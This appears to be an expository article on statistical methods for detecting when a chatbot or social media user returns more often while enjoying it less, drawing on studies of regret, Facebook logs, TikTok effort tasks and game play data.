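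Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, captured a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 17 Android users for a week. They also asked participants about their intentions as they used their phones, and had an AI model classify 34,313 images of social media use. Each evening, participants reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They most regretted use with no particular purpose and, within social media, viewing recommended content and comments. When participants opened a social media app to message someone, they ended up doing something else there more than 60% of the time, but straying from the original intention increased regret only slightly.

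In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, answered a short survey after leaving a social media app, which produced 1,445 rated sessions in a week. Regret correlated at 0.48 with having stayed longer than intended, but only 0.20 with the session's actual length. When the analysis accounted for overstaying, the estimated effect of session length fell by half.

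One possible reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues asked what people meant to do, while Ahmed and colleagues asked how long they had meant to stay. Another is that Ahmed and colleagues asked about the intended length after the session, in the same survey as the regret question. Someone who feels bad about a session may conclude that it ran longer than they intended. Asking people beforehand how long they plan to stay would prevent regret from affecting their answer.

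In the same study, regret correlated at only −0.18 with how meaningful the session had been. People regretted some sessions they found meaningful and didn't regret many they found meaningless, so a provider can't use either question as a substitute for the other.

About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, and the rest came from stable differences between people. This supports comparing a user with themselves over time, although some of the 80% must be random variation in how people answer.

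When users are asked about regret affects which regrets they report. Guo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research that found people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. A prompt after each session might record Ruth's regret about a pointless argument with the chatbot at midnight. Her regret about not seeing her sister could take months to form, and no single session would be its obvious cause.

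### Compulsion or guilt

People can regret sessions that weren't compulsive. Participants in the study by Cho and colleagues judged their use partly by what they could have gained from doing something else, such as getting work done. Regret in this sense depends on the alternative as well as the app. If Ruth has an exam next week, she may regret a half-hour chat that she chose freely and would have thought worthwhile in the holidays. She could report more regret throughout the exam season without feeling any more drawn to the chatbot.

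People may also have learned to feel guilty about using apps. News stories and politicians often describe apps as addictive, and someone who has absorbed that message might report regret after ordinary use. In the Facebook study described below, Ernala, Burke and colleagues asked people whether they felt they spent too little or too much time there. The answers correlated at only 0.24 with the time they actually spent, so many people who thought they used Facebook too much can't have been especially heavy users. Learned guilt would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in how much time people can spare.

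The session studies offer some evidence that guilt is not the whole explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret varied a great deal within the same person, whereas a general belief that social media is bad should produce similar regret after every session. Regret was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for sessions between midnight and 10 am, even after they adjusted for session length. Guo and colleagues' finding about purposeless use is also consistent with poor control, or at least habit.

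But guilt can also be specific to certain habits or apps. People learn, for example, that scrolling in bed is a bad habit. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, regret averaged 3.8 for YouTube sessions and 1.7 for LinkedIn sessions. That could be because LinkedIn serves people's goals better, or because nobody criticizes them for using it.

An experiment could test whether users learn to report regret from articles about addictive apps. Researchers could give half of a group of users such articles and the other half articles on another subject, then track both groups' regret and logs. If the first group reported more regret with no change in how often it opened the app or overshot limits set in advance, the extra regret would be learned. Researchers can't answer the question by comparing regret with a diagnosis because, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*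 notes, neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, defines social media addiction as a disorder.

Users may report regret because they feel guilty about using an app or because they use it compulsively. Until someone separates these two causes, a provider should treat regret as a reason to ask a user more questions. Reports of trying to stop and failing would be stronger evidence of compulsion, because guilt alone doesn't make an attempt to quit fail.

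### Who answers, and what they remember

With all these instruments, most users don't answer, and those who do may be unusual. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?*, recruited 49,934 people in 15 countries through a message at the top of the Facebook feed. Compared with a random sample of users, the respondents had spent 115% more time on the site in the previous month but had made 14% fewer visits, which implies that their average visit was about two and a half times as long. People who open an app for a moment and leave are less likely to stop for a survey, so an in-app survey could under-represent the frequent checkers that a provider wants to find.

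Non-response can also distort one person's record. Suppose Ruth rates about one session in five. If she used to rate sessions that pleased her and now rates those that annoy her, her average rating will fall even if she enjoys her typical session as much as before.

Average satisfaction can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose that in January, half of 100 users rate a chatbot 8 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. By April, 30 of the users who rated it 4 have quit, and everyone else gives the same rating as before. The average is now 6.9, which the provider may mistake for an improvement. Following the same people over time avoids this error for those who stay, but the provider gets no further ratings from those who left.

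Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Several workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because most things seem at least "worth your time". YouTube responded with a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which separates favourable answers more finely. On an ordinary five-point scale, Ruth's fall from 7 to 5 out of 10 might appear as a 4 both times. Random error in the scores also makes any gap calculated from them less reliable.

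The last problem is memory, which Ernala and colleagues measured directly. Each participant answered one of ten questions about how much they used Facebook, and the researchers compared the answers with the company's server logs. Answers to the best question, which asked how many times a day people visited, had a correlation of 0.42 with the logs. The correlation was 0.40 for the best question about time spent and 0.23 for the worst of the ten.

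People generally overestimated how long they spent on Facebook and underestimated how often they visited. When asked how many hours they typically spent there a day, they answered four on average, but the true figure was 1.3. People who thought their answers were accurate were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

A provider has the logs, so it doesn't need to ask Ruth how often she opened the app. But if she believes she spent four hours a day on it when she spent one, she may regret three hours a day that she didn't spend there. And if she has forgotten most of her visits, her regret may cover only the few she remembers.

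Asking sooner helps. Ahmed and colleagues kept only surveys that participants completed within an hour of a session, and within that hour the delay made no measurable difference to regret. Guo and colleagues made recall easier by showing people their own screenshots before asking what they regretted. A provider could similarly show Ruth her log before asking about her month, though seeing 100 sessions might itself make her feel guilty about them.

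## Calculating the gap between return and satisfaction

Suppose the chatbot's provider settles on a 30-minute session gap and one question, "How much did you enjoy this visit?", with answers out of 10. Ruth's first four months look like this:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Average rating | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The provider wants one figure for how far the two rows have moved apart.

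### From two trends to one number

The first step is to fit a straight line to each row. If $t_j$ is the month and $y_j$ is that month's value, the slope of the line is

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

where a bar means an average. Ruth's slopes are 5 extra sessions a week and −0.6 rating points for each month that passes. Comparing only January with April would give −0.67 points a month. The fitted line uses all four months, so one odd month at either end does less damage.

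Sessions and rating points are different units, so the second step is to standardise each slope by expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average user's slope. Suppose the average user adds one weekly session a month, with a standard deviation of 2. Ruth adds five, so her standardised return trend is (5 − 1)/2, or 2. If ratings fall by 0.1 points a month on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ruth's fall by 0.6, her standardised rating trend is (−0.6 + 0.1)/0.5, or −1. Subtracting the rating trend from the return trend gives a gap of 3. Psychologists often compare two reports about the same person in this way, according to *Adolescent Loneliness and Social Skills*, which compares teenagers' opinions of their own social skills with their classmates' opinions.

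A standardised trend of zero means that a user's trend matches the average. If a redesign makes everyone enjoy the chatbot less, a user whose enjoyment falls at the average rate scores zero. A large gap also doesn't always mean that return and satisfaction are moving in opposite directions. Someone whose trend is 3 standard deviations above average on return and 1 above on rating has a gap of 2, but on the figures above they enjoy the chatbot more every month.

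Sorting users by the direction of their unstandardised slopes avoids both problems:

| | Rating rising | Rating falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Return rising** | Visits more, enjoys it more | Visits more, enjoys it less |
| **Return falling** | Visits less, enjoys it more | Visits less, enjoys it less |

Ruth belongs in the top right, but so does someone whose rating falls by 0.01 points a month, while someone whose rating rises by 0.01 goes in the top left. Divergence includes flat ratings, and a fitted slope is almost never exactly zero, so the provider also has to decide how small a change counts as flat. *Examining parent and youth experiences of familism* discusses the same choice for disagreements between parents and children. It warns that such groups are easy to read but depend on arbitrary cutoffs and reduce statistical power.

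The rate at which satisfaction falls also depends on whether it is measured per session or per week. A fall of 1 point per 100 sessions is 0.1 points a week for someone who visits 10 times a week and 0.25 points a week for someone who visits 25 times. If the provider measures the fall per week, people who visit more will seem to tire of the chatbot faster, even if ratings fall by the same amount per session for everyone.

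### How much of the gap is noise

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation across users that comes from real differences and not from measurement error. For the difference between two standardised scores, it is

$$r_{\text{gap}} = \frac{r_{xx} + r_{yy} - 2r_{xy}}{2 - 2r_{xy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the return trend, $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the rating trend, and $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the two trends across users. The denominator is the total variance of the gap, because each standardised trend has a variance of 1. The numerator is the part of that variance due to real differences, as long as the errors in the two trends are uncorrelated.

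If the two trends have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.2, the reliability of the gap is (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4)/(2 − 0.4), or about 0.31. The gap is less reliable than either trend because subtracting one from the other removes part of what they share but keeps the errors from both. If the provider measured Ruth's gap of 3 again over another four months and her true trends stayed the same, it should expect a gap of about 0.9.

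Difference scores aren't always this unreliable. Two trends with reliabilities of 0.8 and the same correlation would give a gap reliability of 0.75. Trends that reliable are hard to get, though. *Adolescent loneliness in the United States* reports reliabilities of 0.80–0.91 for young people's typical levels on several mental health scales, but only 0.21–0.37 for their individual trends, even though most participants had four rounds of data. If both of the app's trends had a reliability of 0.3, the gap's reliability would be about 0.13. The return trend should be more reliable than 0.3 because the log captures every visit, but the rating trend may not be.

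A provider with a hundred million users is hardly better placed to judge Ruth than one with a few thousand, because adding users doesn't improve the estimate of any one person's trend. Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, simulated people whose true trends they knew, with noise making up half the variation in each measurement. Estimates of those trends correlated with the true ones at 0.41 with two measurements per person and 0.57 with three. Going from 200 people to 2,000 left the typical correlation about the same, and only more measurements of each person improved it.

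The gap can also appear to explain an outcome when one of its two measures accounts for most of the relationship. Visser, Pat-el and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Difference Scores*, measured 135 adults' self-esteem with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test. The difference between the scores appeared to explain depression and anxiety, but when they entered the scores separately, the questionnaire score accounted for most of the relationship. Similarly, a provider might find that the gap predicts problematic use when return frequency alone would have predicted it just as well.

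Visser and colleagues recommend a regression that keeps both parts. With $X$ for the return trend, $Y$ for the rating trend and $P$ for a later measure of problematic use, it is

$$P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 Y + \beta_3 X^2 + \beta_4 XY + \beta_5 Y^2 + \text{error}$$

Using the gap alone assumes that $\beta_2 = -\beta_1$ and that the last three coefficients are zero. The regression tests those assumptions. Its squared terms make it sensitive to outliers, which is a problem here because the users a provider most wants to understand may be outliers.

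### How many ratings it takes to see a fall

In a four-week chatbot trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that people's ratings of how engaging they found the friendlier versions fell by an average of 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale. Suppose Ruth's enjoyment falls at exactly that rate, and that her individual ratings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is an assumption. The standard error of her estimated slope, meaning its typical error, is

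$$SE = \frac{15}{\sqrt{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

for $n$ ratings from consecutive sessions. With 20 ratings, the sum is 665 and the standard error is about 0.58, more than three times the fall itself. Over those 20 sessions her enjoyment drops by about 3 points in total, which disappears in a scatter of 15. Nearly four times in ten, the fitted line would slope upwards, and the provider would put her among the users who enjoy the chatbot more and more.

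The standard error shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate, because later sessions are further from the middle of the record and so have more influence on the estimated trend. At about 72 rated sessions, the fall equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. Even then, Ruth's estimate would pass the threshold only about half the time, since it is as likely to be below the true value as above it. The provider would need about 90 ratings to detect a fall like hers four times out of five.

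Spreading the ratings out reduces the number needed. If Ruth rates one session in five, and her enjoyment keeps falling by 0.17 points per session whether she rates it or not, 25 ratings over about 125 sessions are enough to reach two standard errors. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* argues against pessimism about small numbers of measurements, because even two can measure a straight-line change well if they are reliable and far enough apart. But Ruth's enjoyment would have to fall steadily by about 21 points over those 125 sessions, which is a lot to assume. The provider would also have to wait five weeks, at her April rate of use, before noticing anything.

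A group average can show the same fall much sooner because individual errors mostly cancel out. About 800 people in the trial used the friendlier versions. Suppose their true slopes vary around −0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is also an assumed figure. Combined with the measurement error of 0.58, this gives the estimated slopes a standard deviation of about 0.77. The standard error of their average is 0.77 divided by the square root of 800, or about 0.027, so the average fall is more than six standard errors from zero.

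On the same assumptions, and if the slopes follow a bell curve, about 37% of those 800 people would find the chatbot *more* engaging over time. From the average, a provider could learn that a version of its chatbot was becoming less engaging, but not for which users.

These figures also give the reliability of one person's trend. *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance* (Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues, 2018) discusses a standard formula that divides the true variance of the slopes by the true variance plus the squared standard error. Here the result is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.34), or about 0.42. So if users' trends vary this much, the 0.4 in the earlier example corresponds to roughly 20 ratings from each user.

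### Divergence when no user has changed

Users who leave can shift average return as well as the average rating, and so make the two diverge. Suppose an app has two kinds of user, and nobody's behaviour or enjoyment changes between January and April:

| | Sessions a week | Rating | Users in January | Users in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users | 5 | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| Frequent users | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

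Half of the occasional users leave, perhaps because they finished what they came to do. Average return rises from 9 to 11.7 sessions a week, and the average rating falls from 7.4 to 7.0. A dashboard would show return and satisfaction diverging, even though none of the remaining users changed how often they return or what rating they give.

In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed more than a billion comments and posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2014. Average monthly posts per active user rose in the early years because less active people left. Those who stayed had posted more from the beginning, so the rise did not show that people posted more the longer they stayed. This is survivorship, where the users who remain are not typical of those who joined.

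New users can also distort an average. Average comment length on Reddit fell by a fifth between 2007 and 2014, but when users are grouped by the year they joined, it rose in every group with enough data to compare. Newcomers wrote shorter comments and far outnumbered earlier users, so they pulled the overall average down. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the same way, an app's average rating could fall while every existing user's rating rises, if many less enthusiastic users join.

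The obvious remedy is to calculate each user's trend, then average the trends separately for each group of users who joined around the same time. This still leaves out anyone who quit early, possibly including some of those with the worst experience. Dropout matters less in the trial because 91% of those who started using the chatbot reached the final session, and that proportion didn't differ between versions.

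Individual trends have a different problem, regression to the mean. An unusually high or low score is partly luck, and the luck doesn't usually repeat. Suppose users rate an app 6 on average and a single week's ratings have a reliability of 0.5. People who averaged 9 in their first week will average about 7.5 later, even if they like the app as much as before. People who happened to visit very little that week will tend to visit more. A provider that selects its happy, occasional users and follows them for three months will therefore find rising return and falling ratings, even if the app has no effect on either.

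To avoid this, it could choose users by their scores in one week and start measuring their trends from the next.

The same drift can make a useless remedy look effective. If the provider flags the users with the largest gaps in April and sends them a reminder to take breaks, most of their gaps will shrink in the following months with or without the reminder. To measure the reminder's effect, the provider has to withhold it from a random half of the flagged users and compare the two halves.

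### Modelling return and rating together

Instead of subtracting one trend from the other, an analyst can estimate both in a single model:

$$S_{it} = a_i + b_i t + e_{it}, \qquad R_{it} = c_i + d_i t + f_{it}$$

$S_{it}$ is user $i$'s number of sessions in week $t$, and $R_{it}$ is that user's rating. Each user has a starting level and a slope for both sessions and ratings, and the last term in each equation is the week's departure from the trend. In the model, users' levels and slopes are drawn from one joint distribution, and fitting the model estimates how they vary together. The provider can then check whether the users whose sessions rise fastest ($b_i$) are the ones whose ratings fall fastest ($d_i$).

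The usual shortcut is to fit separate models for return and satisfaction, extract a slope for each user from both, and correlate the slopes as if they were exact measurements. This ignores the uncertainty in each slope, which can make weak evidence of a link look strong. Houslay and Wilson (2017) give an example with two animal personality traits in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*. The shortcut gave a p-value of 0.0019, but a joint model of the same data gave 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

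Separate models also cause problems for the four-group method. They pull each user's slope towards the group average, most strongly when the user has supplied little data. This makes the slopes more accurate overall but can change which group a user falls into. With an average slope of −0.17 and a reliability of 0.42, a user whose own ratings rose by 0.2 points per session gets an estimated slope of about −0.01 and is placed in the group with falling enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four profiles by the signs of slopes estimated this way.

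A joint model can report a probability instead of a label. If Ruth's 20 ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, the assumptions above give about a 67% chance that her enjoyment is truly falling. A full model would combine that with the evidence from her visits to give the chance that she is diverging. Houslay and Wilson consider it entirely proper to use such estimates to pick out individuals, but they object to treating the estimates as error-free data in a further test.

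The joint model can also use data from people with few ratings. *Individual variation in reaction norms but no directional selection in reproductive plasticity*, a study of wild birds, points out that fitting a separate line to each individual means discarding those with few measurements. For an app, that could be most users. The joint model compensates for missing ratings partly by using the visit log, which is complete. But if most people who visit more also enjoy the app more, the model will raise its estimate of Ruth's enjoyment slightly because her visits are rising. This makes an exceptional user look ordinary, so a provider looking for compulsive use could miss her. The model also can't correct for ratings that are missing because she was too annoyed to give them, unless the analyst models that as well.

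Houslay and Wilson acknowledge that joint models need a lot of data. When a joint model fails to produce a sensible answer, they advise against going back to the shortcut, because the data are probably insufficient to answer the question.

Analysts can also link return and satisfaction visit by visit. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a model of event times can attach another quantity to each event, such as an earthquake's magnitude. For an app, this could be the user's rating. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* models visits as depending on the last rating. It converts each wait between visits into a rate, so a two-day wait counts as half a visit per day.

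With enough ratings, the provider could see whether Ruth waits longer to return after a session she rates 3 than after one she rates 9. If she did in January but by April returns equally fast after both, the timing of her visits no longer depends on how much she enjoyed the last one. The difference score can't show that change because it keeps only the overall direction of each record.

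## Evidence from social media and games

Most studies of social media and games measure each person once, so they can show whether heavy or troubled users enjoy an app less than other people do, but not whether anyone's enjoyment has fallen.

### Asking people about urges and pleasure

Ihssen and Wadsley pooled three online surveys of young adults, most of them students at Durham University. Of the 358 usable respondents, 240 answered questions about both wanting and liking. Four statements covered liking, such as "Using social media makes me happy", and four covered wanting, such as having a strong urge to check social media on waking up. Respondents also estimated how often they checked their main account and how long they spent on social media each day. Eight more statements covered problems, such as neglected obligations and failed attempts to cut down.

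The correlations were:

| | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of checking | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Time spent | 0.35 | 0.14 |

People with stronger urges to use social media checked it more often and reported more problems. How much people enjoyed social media was almost unrelated to either. This looks like wanting without liking, but the survey's design probably inflates the figures for wanting.

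Respondents reported their own checking by choosing one of six options, from "at least once every 15 min" to "not every day". The best question that Ernala and colleagues tried correlated at only 0.42 with Facebook's logs, which is weaker than the 0.57 correlation between the Durham students' urges and their reported checking. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the 0.57 comes from how people see themselves. Someone who thinks she is hooked may report strong urges and constant checking regardless of what her phone recorded.

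The statements on the wanting scale also resemble those on the problem scale. On the wanting scale, people said whether they needed to check social media before going to bed. On the problem scale, they said whether they felt nervous or restless after not checking for a while, and whether they had felt an urge to spend more time on social media. People who agree with the first statement will probably agree with the other two, so the two scales would correlate even if urges caused no harm. The problem scale has no statements that similarly resemble the liking statements.

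Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, repeated the test with 411 people and a different problem scale. They predicted in advance that wanting to use social media would correlate with checking it and with reporting problems, and that liking it would not. Wanting did correlate with both, at roughly 0.4 (worked out from their regressions), but liking also correlated with checking (0.24) and problems (0.23). After the analysis controlled for wanting, liking had no significant link to problems.

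The second study also cast doubt on a different measure of wanting. In the first, respondents rated how much each social media app's logo made them want to check the app. These ratings correlated at 0.44 with problematic use. In the second, Wadsley and Ihssen also showed logos of ordinary apps, such as an app store, and subtracted those ratings from the ratings for social media apps. The correlation with problematic use fell to 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Some people may say they want to check an app whichever logo they see.

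Researchers used a reaction-time task that didn't rely on self-report. Participants pressed one key to "approach" a logo, which made it grow on the screen, and another to back away from it. They approached social media logos in 666 milliseconds on average and ordinary app logos in 784. People with a stronger approach bias checked slightly more often but had no more problems than anyone else. If the task measures wanting, most young adults want social media to some degree, and how strongly they want it doesn't identify which of them have problems.

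These two studies also allow a rough test of whether the gap between wanting and liking is worth calculating. If $W$ is wanting, $L$ is liking and $P$ is problematic use, the correlation between the standardised gap and problematic use is

$$r_{\text{gap},P} = \frac{r_{WP} - r_{LP}}{\sqrt{2 - 2r_{WL}}}$$

In both studies, wanting alone correlated more strongly with problematic use than the gap between wanting and liking did, so a provider that had asked these people about their urges could have identified problematic use better by ignoring their enjoyment. In the first study, the correlation was 0.63 for wanting and 0.54 for the gap, calculated as (0.63 + 0.04)/√1.56 using the 0.22 correlation between wanting and liking. In the second, it was 0.41 for wanting and 0.16 for the gap, because liking rose with problematic use and subtracting it removed useful information.

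File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) asked about wanting less directly in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*. They asked 749 people, recruited through social media and a Hungarian news site, which of four substances and ten behaviours they had overdone in the past year. The behaviours included gaming, social media, shopping and work. For each one they had overdone, participants imagined being about to start, in the middle and finished. They rated how good or bad they would feel at each point (liking) and how much willpower they would need to hold back (wanting).

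File and colleagues chose willpower as a measure because a recovering drinker may sincerely not want a drink but still struggle to refuse one. The measure isn't pure, though, because breaking a habit can take willpower without any urge, and so can leaving a party that is still fun.

They compared these ratings with intensity of use, which combined how often people did an activity in a week with how much they did on those days. More intense users expected to need more willpower at all three points. These users also reported slightly less liking before and during the activity, but the models explained only 1–2% of the variation in liking. This difference looks more certain than it should because the analysis treated 2,770 ratings from 679 people as if each came from a separate person.

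People who engaged moderately in the ten behaviours expected to feel slightly good afterwards, while those who engaged intensely expected to feel neutral. For substances the pattern was reversed, and File and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. The behaviour ratings are a reason to ask app users how they feel some time after a visit as well as during it, although guilt could also lower the later rating.

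Everyone who answered these questions already thought they were overdoing the activity. The study therefore compares more and less intense use among people who are at least a little worried about it, and has no ratings from people who play or scroll a great deal and are content with that.

### Facebook's logs and a surprising rating

With company logs, researchers don't have to rely on users to report how often they check an app. Cheng, Burke and Davis, who all worked at Facebook, surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and matched their answers to server records from the previous four weeks, using a 60-second gap to separate sessions (*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, 2019).

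To count as a problematic user, a person had to report a serious effect on sleep, relationships, work or school, or life in general. They also had to report either very little control over their time on Facebook or strong concern about missing posts. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, the researchers estimated that 3.1% met both conditions. They call this an upper bound because many other definitions require more symptoms.

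They then compared problematic users with others of the same age and gender who had similar numbers of friends and had been on Facebook for as long:

| | Problematic users compared with others |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 13.5% more |
| Time on Facebook | 21.6% more |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more |
| Share of time on the News Feed | 7.7% lower |
| Temporarily deactivated their account | 2.6 times as likely |
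| How valuable they found their time on Facebook | 9.1% higher |

The differences in use are modest, and the two groups overlap heavily, which makes it hard to pick out individuals. Problematic users also visited during more distinct hours of the day, and that measure separated the groups slightly better than the number of sessions did. They had a higher message count and spent a smaller share of their time on the feed, which doesn't fit the usual picture of helpless scrolling.

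Deactivation is the most telling entry because it is an action, not just a feeling. Everyone in the survey was using Facebook again when they answered, so all those who had deactivated their accounts had come back. Leaving and returning may be the closest thing in a log to a failed attempt to stop. But some people may have meant to leave only until an exam was over, and problematic users gave Facebook much the same reasons for deactivating as other users did.

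Surprisingly, people who said Facebook was damaging their lives, and whose logs showed more use, rated their time there as more valuable than other people did (last row).

Cheng and colleagues consider whether this is cognitive dissonance, in which people justify the hours they have spent by deciding that the hours were worthwhile. They doubt it because problematic users didn't rate their Facebook interactions as any more meaningful, and they would expect self-justification to raise ratings of both the time and the interactions. This isn't a strong test, because people can defend the time they spend by calling it valuable without claiming that their conversations are profound. The researchers prefer the explanation that problematic use has good and bad sides, so people can get real value from a service and still feel they rely on it too much.

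The definition may be part of the answer. Strong concern about missing important posts counted as a problem with control or preoccupation. A user who loves Facebook, stays up too late reading it and worries about missing her friends' news would meet both conditions even if she felt entirely in control. Including people like her would raise the group's average rating.

Life events could do the same. People who had recently been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and people who had just moved to a new city were about twice as likely. Being alone in a new city could lead someone to message old friends late at night, value being able to, and sleep badly.

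Survivorship bias may also have contributed, because the survey missed anyone who had quit Facebook for good, and troubled users who got little from it were presumably the most likely to quit. The question also measured how much users valued Facebook, which is different from how much they liked it.

The 3.1% estimate depends heavily on the definition used. A later study inside the company found that one in eight users, four times the earlier figure, reported compulsive use affecting their sleep, work or relationships, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Reportedly Aware of ‘Problematic Issue’ Of Usage* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on leaked documents. Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, replied in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* that the later study had deliberately covered more, including whether people felt guilty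 about their use.

In its published notes on that study, Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, lists further reasons for caution:

- The questions assumed that people had a problem, for example by asking how often they found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, and this could inflate the estimates.
- Answers may reflect cultural norms and media stories about social media.
- The study couldn't tell whether Facebook disturbed people's sleep or whether people who slept badly turned to Facebook.
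- Engaged users probably have more notifications to respond to in the first place, so responding to many of them needn't be a sign of compulsion.

Meta had an obvious interest in playing the figure down, but the objections are sound, and some apply to the 2019 study too. Respondents in that study could say how much Facebook hurt their relationships, but not that it helped them. The study's problematic users were also about twice as likely as others to have seen posts or comments about social media or phone addiction. They may have learned to feel guilty from this material, or they may have sought it out because they were struggling.

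### Measuring wanting by effort

Animal researchers measure wanting by how hard a rat will work for a reward. Gunschera and colleagues adapted the idea to TikTok so they didn't have to rely on what people said about their urges.

Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept a clicking challenge. The easiest required 30% of their maximum clicking speed for 8 seconds and the hardest 90% for 17 seconds. Completing a challenge earned two to five points, while declining it earned one point after a wait of the same length. The researchers told participants that their points would determine how much of a later waiting period they could spend on TikTok instead of reading magazines. Everyone actually got the same amount of time on TikTok, and they rated how pleasant it was while using it.

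The researchers then fitted a model of each person's choices, in which the chance of accepting a challenge is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + V)}}$$

Here $V$ is the challenge's value to the person, which rises with the points on offer and falls with the effort required, at rates that differ between people. The other term, $\alpha$, is a general readiness to accept challenges whatever the points and effort, and Gunschera and colleagues treat it as wanting. When $V$ is zero, someone with an $\alpha$ of 0 accepts half of the challenges and someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 accepts 73%.

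In their first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked for access to TikTok in one session and Netflix in another, about a week apart. The gap between wanting and liking was 0.37 standard deviations larger for TikTok, but only because participants found it less pleasant. They were about equally willing to work for both. The set-up may be one reason TikTok was less pleasant, since people chose something to watch on a tablet in the Netflix session but used their own phones in the TikTok session. A larger gap can therefore mean that a product is less enjoyable and no more compelling.

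The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. The gap was about the same in both groups and was unrelated to scores on a standard questionnaire about social media addiction. People who felt addicted liked TikTok about 0.4 standard deviations more than the others did.

Feeling addicted is a loose criterion. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 30% believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6% reached the cutoff on the problem scale. Some of the 122 may just have been keen users, who would enjoy TikTok more.

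This experiment also included a devaluation test. Everyone worked for ordinary TikTok in one block and for TikTok in greyscale with the sound off in the other. The change made TikTok less pleasant by nearly one standard deviation but had almost no effect on how much people wanted it, an estimated 0.005 standard deviations. The data were between six and seven times as likely if there was no effect on wanting as if there was one.

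One interpretation is that wanting is separate from liking, so people will work as hard for a dull grey TikTok as for the normal one, much as regular popcorn eaters ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. But the sample as a whole showed this persistence, and the group that felt addicted responded, if anything, slightly more to the change than the others. Persistence of this kind therefore couldn't serve as a sign of a problem.

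The less exciting interpretation is that $\alpha$ doesn't measure how much people want TikTok. If each point earns a duller few minutes, people should care less about points, which would lower $V$ in the model. $\alpha$ is defined as what remains after accounting for points and effort. It could largely reflect a preference for clicking over sitting idle, or a wish to be a cooperative participant. Neither should depend on whether the reward is TikTok, Netflix or TikTok in grey, or on whether someone feels addicted. Such a measure would give roughly the results the researchers obtained.

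Gunschera and colleagues defend the measure by citing studies in which drugs and other interventions affecting dopamine changed how hard animals and people would work for rewards. These studies support effort as a measure of motivation in general, but they don't show that this parameter can distinguish a strong desire for an app from a weak one. A simple check would be to have the same people work for something almost nobody wants, such as ten minutes of looking at a blank screen. If $\alpha$ stayed as high as before, we could conclude nothing about TikTok from the null results. If it fell sharply, the null results would be strong evidence against unusual wanting.

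Even at face value, the comparison between the groups is weak. The data were only about one and a half times as likely if wanting was equal across the groups as if it differed, and the estimate is compatible with a gap of up to 0.4 standard deviations. The task may also miss brief urges set off by cues. Someone who feels a strong urge whenever her phone buzzes could be no more willing than anyone else to click a mouse for half an hour.

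Gunschera and colleagues conclude that problematic social media use probably works differently from drug addiction. They may be right, but their evidence about liking is much better than their evidence about wanting. The liking result doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and it is consistent with what Cheng and colleagues found about value.

### Games with play logs

Games companies have shared play logs with academics. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, obtained two weeks of play records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America for players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. They matched these records to the players' answers to questions about their well-being. People who played more tended to report slightly higher well-being.

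Like some Facebook users, some *Animal Crossing* players greatly overestimated their use. The highest estimate was 161 hours in two weeks, while the longest playing time in the logs was just under 100 hours.

People with more free time may both play more and feel better, so a positive correlation doesn't show that playing made anyone happier. The correlation also doesn't hold consistently. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) covers 703 casual American players who had together logged more than 140,000 hours across 150 Nintendo Switch games. Their playing time didn't predict well-being over any period from an hour to a year. Tests for a negligible effect were inconclusive, so the researchers couldn't rule out a meaningful one.

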